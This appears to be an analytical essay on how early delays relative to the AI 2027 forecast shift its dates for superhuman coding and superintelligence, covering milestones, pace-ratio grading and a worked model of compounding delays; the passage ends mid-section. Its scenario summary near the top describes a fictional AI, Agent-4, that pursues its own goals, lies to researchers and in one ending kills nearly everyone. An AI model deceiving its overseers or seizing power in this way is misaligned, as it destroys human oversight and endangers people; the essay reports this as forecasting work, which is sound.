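# How early delays against the AI 2027 scenario affect its dates for superhuman coding and superintelligence

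## What did AI 2027 predict, and what counts as being late?

AI 2027 is a forecast in the form of a story. It follows a fictional American company from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, as the company's AI systems take over its programming, then its research, and finally surpass the best humans at every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the measurable predictions with events and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A slow start could move the later dates by months, by years or hardly at all.

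The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has five authors. In a shorter scenario published in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo foresaw chip export controls and AI models that reason step by step in text. Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean (then a Harvard student) supplied the computing and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The five drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

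### The story and its calendar

OpenBrain, the company in the scenario, stands in for whichever real company leads, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 it sells AI agents that can run errands on a computer but often bungle them. Its coding agents are more useful, and OpenBrain decides to focus its next model, Agent-1, on AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. Late in 2026 a cheaper version of Agent-1 severely disrupts the job market for junior programmers.

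Progress speeds up in the scenario in 2027. Manuel's partial repost on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the chapters for that year up to September. In January Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress, and in February China steals it. In March two research breakthroughs lead to Agent-3, which automates coding completely. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. By June most of the human staff have nothing useful to add. The September chapter introduces Agent-4, and each copy is better at AI research than any person.

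Agent-4 also has goals of its own, and OpenBrain's researchers catch it lying. A committee of company and government representatives must choose between slowing down and continuing to race, with China only months behind. In the "race" ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and by 2030 the AIs have killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humanity survives. The dates people quote come from the race ending.

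AI 2027 is less certain about events after 2026. Through the end of that year, it mostly extends straight trend lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, the scenario depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, and AI 2027 treats it as plausible that this stretch could go up to five times slower or faster than written. The dates for superhuman systems depend on this feedback loop, but only the predictions based on trend lines can be graded so far.

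### The milestones

In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic define the first milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). To reach it, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The tasks include building and running experiments but not deciding which experiments are worth running. Skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results is called research taste.

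A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also has research taste, so it can do the whole job of the best human researcher, again with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. The intermediate step between SAR and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). The gap between SIAR and the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best human researcher and the company's median one. ASI extends that kind of superiority from AI research to every cognitive task.

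A second supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates the time from SC to ASI, a period called takeoff. It takes the scenario's March 2027 date for SC as given and assumes no growth in the computing power used for training.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Forecast median, given SC in March 2027 | 80% interval | Algorithmic progress, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
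| SC | March 2027 | March 2027 | none (assumed) | 5 times |
| SAR | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 times |
| SIAR | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 times |
| ASI | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 times |

The scenario's date for superintelligence is four months earlier than the median in its own supplement. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they kept adjusting the forecasts after settling the plot, and that they found the story's dates nearly as plausible. The authors' table also puts SAR in August, while the scenario covers it in the September chapter, so lateness on that milestone can't be measured to the month.

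Later work by the same group uses slightly different milestones. Since the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the first milestone has been the automated coder (AC), which is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AC is a weaker milestone than SC, so comparing an AC forecast with the scenario's March 2027 date for SC understates the delay. When Kokotajlo and Lifland give a date for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), they now mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which must at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks but need not be superintelligent.

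### How much faster is "faster"?

The last column of the table is easy to misread because three different quantities are all reported as "so many times faster".

Suppose AI tools make a company's researchers 50% more productive, a labour uplift of 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that this might make algorithms improve only 15% faster, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments and the tools don't supply any. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in the computing power used for training, which continues at its usual rate. So AI progress as a whole is only 7 or 8% faster, a research speed-up of about 1.075.

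The scenario's "AI R&D progress multiplier" is the middle of these numbers, the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Its value in early 2026 is 1.5, which means that a week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. Because algorithms account for about half of overall progress, this makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. AI 2027 does the same conversion for June 2027, when a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast. A company that reports a labour uplift of 1.5 has therefore not reached the scenario's early-2026 level, although the number is the same.

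The gap between labour and progress widens as coding gets faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders write code about 100 times as fast as people do now. Experiments still take time to run, and people still have to discuss the results and choose what to try next. What the extra coding buys is better use of the machines:

- The company can give all its computing power to the most urgent project without leaving it idle while someone codes (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times).
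- It can find ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It can catch bugs before they ruin a run (1.2 to 2 times).
- It can test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).

The forecasters lower the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Multiplying the factors gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, but they settle on 5, which they call a guess. The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario itself gives 4.

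The late-2027 dates are so close together because of these multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take humans alone, then how much AI help would shorten it. According to the scenario's text, humans alone would take a median of about three and a half years to get from SC to SAR, but it takes about four months with the multiplier rising from 5 to 25 along the way. For the last step, from SIAR to ASI, they estimated 95 years for humans alone and about two months with AI help. If the multipliers turn out much lower, the milestones will be further apart.

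A multiplier compares a company's speed with how fast its people could work without AI at the same moment, not with its own speed a year earlier. If discoveries become harder to make, a company with a multiplier of 2 could be moving no faster than before.

### Whose forecast was 2027?

The scenario's date for a milestone is the month it happens in the story. An author's modal year is the year they think most likely, and their median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The modal year tends to be earlier than the median, because a milestone could arrive decades after the most likely year but only a little before it. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for a superhuman coder (SC) ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

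The year 2027 was close to the modal year for the scenario's authors, but none of them had it as a median by the time they published. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from the end of 2022 until January 2025. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him that an AI could do well on research benchmarks and still be some way from doing the real job. Lifland's median was 2031 for AGI and 2030 for the superhuman coder alone. Jurkovic's median for the superhuman coder was 2028, while three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

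In August 2026, on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why the scenario kept 2027. He recalled that work on the first version began in early 2024, when 2027 was still Kokotajlo's median, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. At the launch, Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", since other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

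Much of the press coverage did not make this distinction. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the old modal year with newer median-based forecasts and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. It also conceded that it had not made its old medians or its new modal year easy to find.

Whether a development counts as late depends on the baseline. A superhuman coder in March 2028 would be a year late by the scenario, about on time by Jurkovic's median, and some two years early by Lifland's. There is also reason to expect a scenario like this one to give dates that are too early. If its authors give each step roughly its most likely duration, the steps that go well will save a month or two, while one that goes badly can add a year. A lag behind the scenario is therefore weak evidence that the authors' actual forecasts were too early.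 The scenario is still the more useful baseline for the near term because it gives dates for intermediate events, whereas a median of 2030 gives no indication of what to expect in 2026.

### Months behind, or a slower pace?

A delay against the scenario can be expressed as a lag or as a pace ratio, and the two lead to different predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from the autumn of 2025, estimated a lag of roughly one month. The AI Futures Project prefers a pace ratio, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. It put the ratio at 0.65 for 2025, and at between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

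If a prediction due four months after publication comes true after five, the lag is one month and the pace ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. The scenario puts the superhuman coder (SC) 23 months after publication. If the lag stays at one month, SC arrives in April 2027. If the pace ratio stays at 0.8 instead, SC takes 23 ÷ 0.8 months, or nearly 29, and arrives around the end of August. These dates are almost five months apart, and the late prediction alone doesn't show which is right.

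A delay in reaching SC may stay the same, grow or shrink by the time superintelligence arrives. In AI 2027, takeoff from SC to superintelligence lasts nine months, from March to December 2027. Suppose SC arrives six months late, in September 2027. If takeoff still lasts nine months, superintelligence arrives in June 2028, also six months late. If takeoff runs at 0.8 times the scenario's pace, it lasts about eleven months and superintelligence arrives in August 2028. The delay could be much larger if late AI systems also mean late help with building their successors. But superintelligence could arrive before June 2028 if, for example, the company used the extra six months to add computing power and so completed takeoff faster than OpenBrain does in the scenario.

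## How far behind the scenario were 2025 and 2026?

If the AI Futures Project is right that progress ran at 65% of the pace in AI 2027, then by the end of 2025, nine months after publication, the real world had covered a little under six months of the scenario and was about three months behind. In August 2026, after sixteen months, Kokotajlo was using a figure of 75%, which implies a lag of four months. The lag grew even though the pace had picked up, because progress was still slower than in the scenario. Both percentages are averages of measurements that disagree widely, so what they imply for the later dates depends on which measurements went into them.

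### How to turn one prediction into a pace

SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In the scenario, the best AI solves 85% of them by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best real result was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That was a gain of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 13 in the scenario. If scores rise in a straight line, progress on this metric was about 0.19 times as fast as in the scenario (2.5 ÷ 13).

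The pace ratio compares gains since April 2025 because comparing levels would overstate progress. A score of 74.5% is 88% of the scenario's 85%, but AI systems already scored close to 74.5% when the scenario came out.

The best score was still below the scenario's prediction at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put it at 80.9%. That was a rise of 8.9 points in nine months, while the scenario had 13 points in about three, so progress was still only about 0.23 times as fast as predicted. However, scores had little room left to rise. All the models that Epoch AI had ever run on the test had together solved 87% of the problems, and a model would have had to solve nearly all of those by itself to score 85%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the test to measure the best coding models, because some of its problems were flawed and models had seen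 solutions in training.

Measuring progress along a straight line works better for test scores than for quantities that grow exponentially. Suppose a scenario has a company's revenue double three times in a year, from 1 to 8, but in reality it doubles only twice, to 4. Two of three doublings is a pace of 0.67, but comparing the gains (3 against 7) gives 0.43. For such quantities, it is safer to find when the scenario reached the real world's current level. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out and $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025. Two or three months of growth in the scenario took six or seven months in reality, so the pace was somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5.

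### The February 2026 grades

The AI Futures Project used data up to the end of 2025, so it left out the coding models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in early 2026. The table gives the main results. The grades for valuation and uplift come from comments that Lifland and Kokotajlo later left on the blog Second Thoughts, and the grade for SWE-bench Verified is the straight-line figure above.

| Metric | Scenario | Reality | Pace ratio |
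|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | about 0.19 |
| Coding time horizon, at 80% success | two different curves | one set of measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Speed-up in algorithmic progress from AI help (uplift) | rising to 1.9 by the end of 2026 | about where the authors had thought it was in April 2025 | 0.17 |
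| Computing power | steady growth | similar growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | mostly on pace |

The exception in the last row is hard to check because companies publish so little about training. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they couldn't rule it out.

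The estimated pace of progress depends on how the predictions are averaged. The AI Futures Project sorted its 15 predictions into categories, averaged within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the details. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, both above the headline figure of 65%.

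This is because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. As a hypothetical example, if all seven were exactly on pace (1.0) and the other eight averaged 0.5, the mean over predictions would be 0.73. If compute were instead one of five equally weighted categories and the other four averaged 0.5, the mean would be 0.6.

The authors prefer the lower figure because they are fairly confident about how many chips companies will have, but much less confident about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce. Since they can track capabilities directly, they don't want nearly half of the grade to depend on compute, which is an input. That seems right for a grade meant to measure progress toward superhuman coders. But weighting the categories equally is also a judgement call, because a single rough guess about uplift then counts as much as all seven compute predictions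 together. With five categories, a grade of 0.17 for uplift instead of 1 lowers the average by about 17 percentage points.

#### Two curves for one prediction

The time-horizon grade has a different problem. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks without help, estimates the length of coding task that the best model completes 80% of the time. The grade compares these estimates with a curve showing what the time horizon would have been at each date if the world were following AI 2027. That curve is a simulation from the April 2025 timelines model, a central one among those that reach a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. Real time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the curve.

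Most people had seen a different curve, on a graph that the authors shared when they published AI 2027. That graph contained an error. The same data give a ratio of 0.66 against its curve, which would put AI well behind schedule, whereas rerunning the model puts AI slightly ahead. The authors add that their newer model would have given a ratio somewhere in between if it had existed in April 2025.

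The corrected curve is the better guide to later dates because it is the one that follows from the model's assumptions and leads to SC in March 2027. But it is reliable only if the model is. For the end of 2026, the April 2025 model's central curve has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. A hand-fitted curve in the newer AI Futures Model, also at the scenario's speed, has a time horizon of about a year on the same date. If the real figure is three weeks, the world will be on pace by the first curve and far behind by the second. The 1.04 therefore depends on an assumption about how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace a company's programmers, and nobody knows how long that is.

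#### What the averages leave out

The authors also went through the 2025 chapters almost sentence by sentence and found most of the descriptions on pace. AI agents that run errands on a computer arrived and struggled to find users, as the scenario predicted. Coding agents did better, with Anthropic's Claude Code earning at an annual rate of over $500 million by September 2025. The race between companies was closer than in the scenario, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine.

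These matches are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the descriptions were already true in April 2025, as the AI Futures Project admits. In the comments on its post, one reader asked why statements about the fictional model Agent-1 counted as correct when, on the group's own graph, Agent-1 had a time horizon of between a week and a month, which suggested that nothing like it existed yet. Another reader said that companies now seemed to release their best models after about a month, while the scenario had led him to expect at least four months of secret use. An author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. That difference could matter later because, in the scenario, OpenBrain does much of its fastest research with models that outsiders can't use.

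A second set of forecasts helps show which misses were specific to AI 2027. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends to the public. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. This check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI wrote up the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

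| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

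SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks to finish below the median forecast. A scenario that had predicted Cybench scores instead would have scored much better for the same year of progress, so the 0.19 is weak evidence about AI in general.

### The argument over the 17%

A few months after the grading, Second Thoughts argued that the 65% was too generous. It considered the most important part of AI 2027 to be how much AI speeds up its own development, and by the authors' estimate this uplift was "only 17% of what they’d predicted". The rest of the 65% came mostly from things not directly related to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

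The second half of this criticism is only partly right. Compute did raise the average, but averaging by category limited its weight. Including the SWE-bench Verified score lowered the total, because it was one of the worst grades. And revenue, which the critic did mention, is a measure of real-world use. Second Thoughts gave it as 80% of the prediction. Lifland replied that 80% was the average of the grades for revenue and valuation. With valuation at 44%, that implies about 116% for revenue, assuming one grade of each. He added that by the time of the exchange, valuations were also roughly on trend, close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026.

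The 17% figure is more confusing, partly because the two authors who replied described it differently. Kokotajlo wrote that uplift had been rising about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. Lifland wrote that the pace of progress was "17% slower" than predicted. Taken literally, that would be a pace ratio of 0.83, which would have made uplift's grade one of the better ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how the possible meanings differ. Suppose the authors believed in April 2025 that AI was making algorithmic progress 1.25 times as fast, and predicted it would be 1.55 times as fast by the grading date. Suppose also that they now think the true multiplier was 1.00 in April 2025 and 1.30 on the grading date.

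- Measured from the old starting point, uplift has risen by 0.05 where the authors predicted 0.30. The pace ratio is 0.17.
- Measured from the revised starting point, it has risen by 0.30, exactly as predicted. The pace ratio is 1.
- The level of uplift, 1.30, is 84% of the predicted 1.55.

The first of these is the published 17%, which Lifland explained compares the authors' latest estimate with their unrevised one from April 2025. The February post also says their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. If so, there was almost no gain from the original starting point, which fits a ratio of 0.17 but not 0.83. Lifland's "17% slower" looks like a slip for "17% as fast", and the phrase in Second Thoughts confused a level with a rate. The blog added corrections after the exchange.

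The authors lowered the starting point mainly because of a randomised trial by METR, published after AI 2027, in which programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, an author said this arguably made the grade "unfairly harsh". One reader suspected that the group was still underestimating uplift. Lifland called the figure an educated guess, because nobody can observe it directly.

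Kokotajlo's defence answers the claim that AI research was speeding up at a sixth of the predicted rate, but it doesn't remove the delay. In the invented example, AI helps the company less than the scenario predicts. The gap is 0.25, which is seven and a half months of progress at the predicted rate of 0.30 every nine months, and it stays that size as long as the two lines are straight and parallel. If Kokotajlo is right about the slope, the delay in uplift is better described as a fixed lag, and the pace ratio exaggerates how much it will grow. The AI Futures Project came close to saying so in August 2026, when it wrote that the low grade was a real way of being behind schedule but that "pace" was a less natural description for it than for the other metrics.

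### The August 2026 grades

The range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reflects different choices about which metrics to include and how to average them. Kokotajlo's 75% is towards the low end.

Taken at face value, even 75% is a large improvement on February's 65%, because the ratio covers the whole period since April 2025, including the slow first nine months. At 65%, the world went through 5.9 months of the scenario in those nine months. At 75% over sixteen months, it had gone through 12 by August 2026, which leaves 6.1 for the roughly seven months of 2026, a pace of nearly 0.9. The low end of the August range implies a pace of about 0.75 for those seven months, and the high end about 1.2, which is faster than the scenario. Other evidence also suggests that AI progress sped up over the winter. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding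 agents had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months.

The February and August gradings didn't measure the same things. The August grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions because they were out of date. It also left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, for lack of data, and it split uplift into separate estimates for publicly available AI models and companies' internal models. Dropping SWE-bench Verified would by itself have raised the average, while dropping the compute predictions, which were mostly on pace, would have lowered it. The rise from 65% therefore reflects both a real change in pace and changes in what was graded, and the two published averages aren't enough to work out how much each contributed.

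Public salience, a survey measure of how much attention people pay to AI, received the worst grade in August, with no progress at all. The authors thought that AI was much more prominent than a year earlier and wondered if they had picked the wrong survey. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had also overestimated public salience for 2025. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

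The authors found the scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The chapter on the middle of the year, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate because, as far as they could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or made a huge push for computing power. They still thought the scenario was roughly right to put Chinese models about six months behind and to give China 12% of the world's AI computing power. By that point in the scenario, OpenBrain's security is supposed to hold off criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees, and the authors doubted that the leading American companies had reached that level.

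### Which grades matter for the later dates

Everything in the scenario after early 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research, so uplift is the most relevant metric. Public salience is the least relevant, because public worry about AI doesn't change how good models are at research. It should probably be left out of the average if the aim is to forecast SC rather than to grade the whole scenario. The same is true of most of the missed predictions about China. These misses could affect how governments react or how hard companies race, but they aren't evidence about how soon an American company will automate its coding.

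Valuation adds little information beyond revenue, because it mostly reflects what investors expect. Those expectations come from the same trends that forecasters look at.

Revenue is harder to interpret. Kokotajlo treats it as fairly direct evidence of what AI can do, since customers don't keep paying for tools that don't work. Second Thoughts replied that the roughly $60 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were then earning combined was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but low compared with what AI ought to be worth if it were as capable as benchmark scores suggest. Both points seem partly right. Revenue is ahead of the scenario, which is a good reason to doubt that AI is impressive only in tests. It is less informative about research, because a company can also earn more by giving customers a larger share of its computing power or by raising its margins, without improving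 its models.

A compute shortfall would be evidence against the scenario's dates, because OpenBrain couldn't do what it does in 2027 without its chips. Having the chips on time is much weaker evidence for those dates, because it is still unclear what the company can do with them.

Benchmarks are the least informative evidence on the point people actually disagree about. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that such AI is decades away. They differ mainly on how much a high score means for real work. RE-Bench is meant to track AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once.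 Time horizons are somewhat better because they measure long tasks on a common scale. By August 2026, though, the authors doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder (AC), and they had come to prefer forecasting AC from coding uplift.

One reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is really two stories. In the first, things carry on much as before until early 2027, and in the second, AI suddenly takes over most office work. He argued that getting the first right doesn't show that the second will follow. His objection is fair for the average, which comes mostly from the first story, but less fair for uplift, which should start rising before the second story begins. Lifland expected plenty of this kind of evidence in advance, but thought it would need careful interpretation. In February he and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to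 be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

They became more confident sooner than that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported in November that METR now put Anthropic's AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress as much as it does in the scenario five months later. METR's estimate is rough and covers only one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, the metric with the lowest grade in February was ahead of the scenario by November, and slow progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 is no longer much reason to expect the later milestones to be late.

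## Does a delay stay the same, stretch or compound?

The simplest way to update AI 2027's dates is to assume that the pace ratio stays constant. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project applied this assumption to takeoff, which it treated as lasting all of 2027 in the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, the project did the same calculation for the automated coder (AC), which would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

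Under this rule the delay keeps growing. At 65%, the start of takeoff moves by about eleven months and the end by about eighteen.

### The arithmetic of a constant pace

A footnote to the August forecast gives the formula for a pace of 75%:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1/0.75) + 2025.25

The number 2025.25 stands for the beginning of April 2025, since the AI Futures Project published the scenario on 3 April. The beginning of 2027 is 1.75 years, or 21 months, later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months take 28 months and end in August 2027. At 60%, they take 35 months and end in March 2028.

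So the formula puts the automation of coding in January 2027, but the scenario has it in March. The February calculation seems to use January as well, because 65% of the pace gives December 2027 if the count runs to January, which fits "late 2027", but March 2028 if it runs to March. The table, which counts from the first day of each month, shows how much the choice matters.

| Pace ratio | Automated coding, if due in January 2027 | Automated coding, if due in March 2027 | Superintelligence, if due in December 2027 |
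|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | March 2028 | June 2028 | September 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |

There is a case for using January in the August forecast, because AC should come somewhat earlier than the scenario's superhuman coder. The case is weaker for the February forecast, when the group was dating full coding automation. Either way, the pace ratio is the bigger source of error, because moving it from 0.60 to 0.75 changes the date by seven months, while the two-month difference in the scenario becomes about three months in reality.

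The AI Futures Project describes the rule as the last step of a forecasting method. The forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and if they are, adjusts the rest of the scenario to the observed speed. The check is needed because a single ratio can't correct a scenario that gets the order or causes of events wrong.

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the rule little weight. In August Kokotajlo moved his AC forecast one month earlier because of it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives his median as November 2027, three months later than the constant-pace date. He was encouraged that the rule roughly agreed with separate extrapolations of time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. But the February grades already included all three measures, so this agreement partly counts the same evidence twice. Lifland's median for AC was January 2030. The constant-pace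 formula gives that date only if progress since April 2025 averages 37% of the scenario's pace, far below any of the group's overall grades.

The group also doubted that the pace would stay constant. In February it expected training compute and the research workforce to grow more slowly. When it adjusted for this, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, starting roughly half a year later and ending a year later than with the stretch alone. Takeoff lasts about twelve months in the original calculation, eighteen after the stretch and twenty-four after the adjustment.

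A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* had used the constant-pace rule in the autumn of 2025. AI systems had nearly reached the scenario's August benchmark scores in late September, about five months after publication instead of four, or 25% longer. If everything takes 25% longer, the dramatic events that the scenario places around January 2027 happen five months later, around June. The commenter also tried 33% longer and got August 2027, which matches the group's result for a pace of 75% because a process at three quarters of the speed takes a third longer.

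The commenter then wondered whether a small delay in reaching certain levels of ability might compound instead, if AI speeds up research only once it reaches them. The commenter was inclined to dismiss this worry because the scenario has no large speed-up from AI in 2025 anyway. But if AI was hardly supposed to help in 2025, the results for that year are weak evidence of how much it will help later.

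### Distance and speed

Separating the distance to a milestone from the speed of progress makes it easier to see when a delay compounds. Let E be the amount of AI progress so far, measured in months at the unaided pace. If E is 30, people would have needed 30 months to get this far without help from AI. METR (2025) uses the same kind of unit when it discusses the possibility that automation compresses many years of progress "at the current rate" into months.

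Two things determine the speed. The base rate, g, is how fast progress would be without AI help, and it equals 1 if it is as fast as expected. The research speed-up, m, is how many times faster progress becomes because of AI. It depends on E, since more advanced AI is more helpful. A small amount of progress dE then takes dE / (g · m(E)) months, and the time to reach a milestone is the sum of all these small steps:

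time to a milestone = ∫ dE / (g · m(E))

The integral runs from the present level of progress to the level at which the milestone arrives. Suppose a milestone is 12 months of unaided progress away. If AI doubles the speed throughout, the milestone takes 6 months to reach. If AI doubles the speed only for the second half of that progress, the first half takes 6 months and the second takes 3, for a total of 9.

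Lifland and Jurkovic used similar logic in one of their April 2025 models. They first estimated how the time horizon would grow with no automation of AI research, then accounted for the speed-ups AI would provide along the way.

The equation gives part of the answer to the commenter's question. If g is 0.75 throughout, every step takes a third longer, so the whole timeline is a third longer, however strongly AI speeds up research. In that case, the constant-pace rule is exactly right. AI starts helping later than in the scenario, but at the same level of capability. The extra third already includes that wait, so adding a penalty for the late start would count the same delay twice.

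A delay grows faster than the constant-pace rule predicts if m is smaller than expected at a given level of capability, or if g falls later on.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and they are there only to compare different kinds of delay. Suppose that m = exp(kE), with k = ln 5 / 30. AI gives no speed-up at the start (m = 1) and makes progress five times as fast by E = 30, which is where coding becomes fully automated. Superintelligence arrives at E = 102.9, where m = 250. With this choice of m, the integral has a simple solution:

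time = (1 − exp(−kE)) / (gk)

When g = 1, coding is fully automatic in month 14.9 and superintelligence arrives in month 18.6. Without any AI help, these milestones would take 30 and 102.9 months. Takeoff lasts less than four months, compared with nine in the scenario. The speed of progress in the example also goes to infinity in month 18.64, just after superintelligence. That isn't realistic, so the dates don't mean much.

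The table compares each problem with an otherwise identical case without it. The E = 5 column represents the kind of early evidence available after a few months.

| Problem | Delay at E = 5 | Delay to automated coding | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off setback of 3 months at the start | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Base rate g is 0.75 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| AI gives no help until E = 5, then improves along the same curve | 0.6 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
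| Feedback is half as strong (k is halved) | 0.3 | 5.7 | 16.4 |
| One-off setback of 3 months, in a world where g halves after month 18 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Base rate g is 0.75, in a world with no feedback (m = 1) | 1.7 | 10 | 34 |

#### A one-off setback

Suppose the company's first big training run fails and it needs three months to repeat it. It then has the same staff, chips and AI capability as it would have had if the first run had succeeded. Since its speed depends only on how advanced its AI is, it passes every later point exactly three months late. The delay neither grows nor shrinks as AI speeds up research, even when the company is moving up to 250 times as fast, because it would have reached each speed three months earlier without the setback.

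A delay stays the same only if nothing else depends on the calendar date. Suppose that g halves after month 18, perhaps because investors stop paying for ever larger data centres. Without the setback, the company has about 0.6 months of work left then. At half speed this takes 1.1 months, so superintelligence arrives in month 19.1. With the setback, the company has 3.6 months of work left, which takes 7.1 months, so superintelligence arrives in month 25.1. The three-month setback therefore delays superintelligence by six months. It delays automated coding by only three months because the company reaches that milestone in month 17.9, just before the slowdown.

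A change that comes on a fixed date can also shorten a delay. If g doubled after month 18 instead, say because a large new data centre opened, the same setback would delay superintelligence by only 1.5 months.

People disagreed about this effect soon after the scenario came out. The April 2025 model assumed that compute and algorithms would keep improving exponentially after 2028, but at half the rate. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* thought even this was too optimistic. The critic argued that if superhuman coding needed growth at current rates until 2028 instead of 2027, AGI might not arrive until the mid-2030s or later under some plausible assumptions about funding. One of the forecasters replied that slower growth seemed plausible but would hardly affect the most likely date or the median, and was very sceptical that a slip to 2028 would delay AGI by so much.

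The work remaining when g falls takes proportionally longer, so halving g turns one remaining year into two. The critic's claim requires that year to become seven or eight, so g would have to fall to about a seventh of its earlier value. A collapse in investment could cause that, but an ordinary slowdown in the growth of computing power wouldn't.

#### A slower base rate

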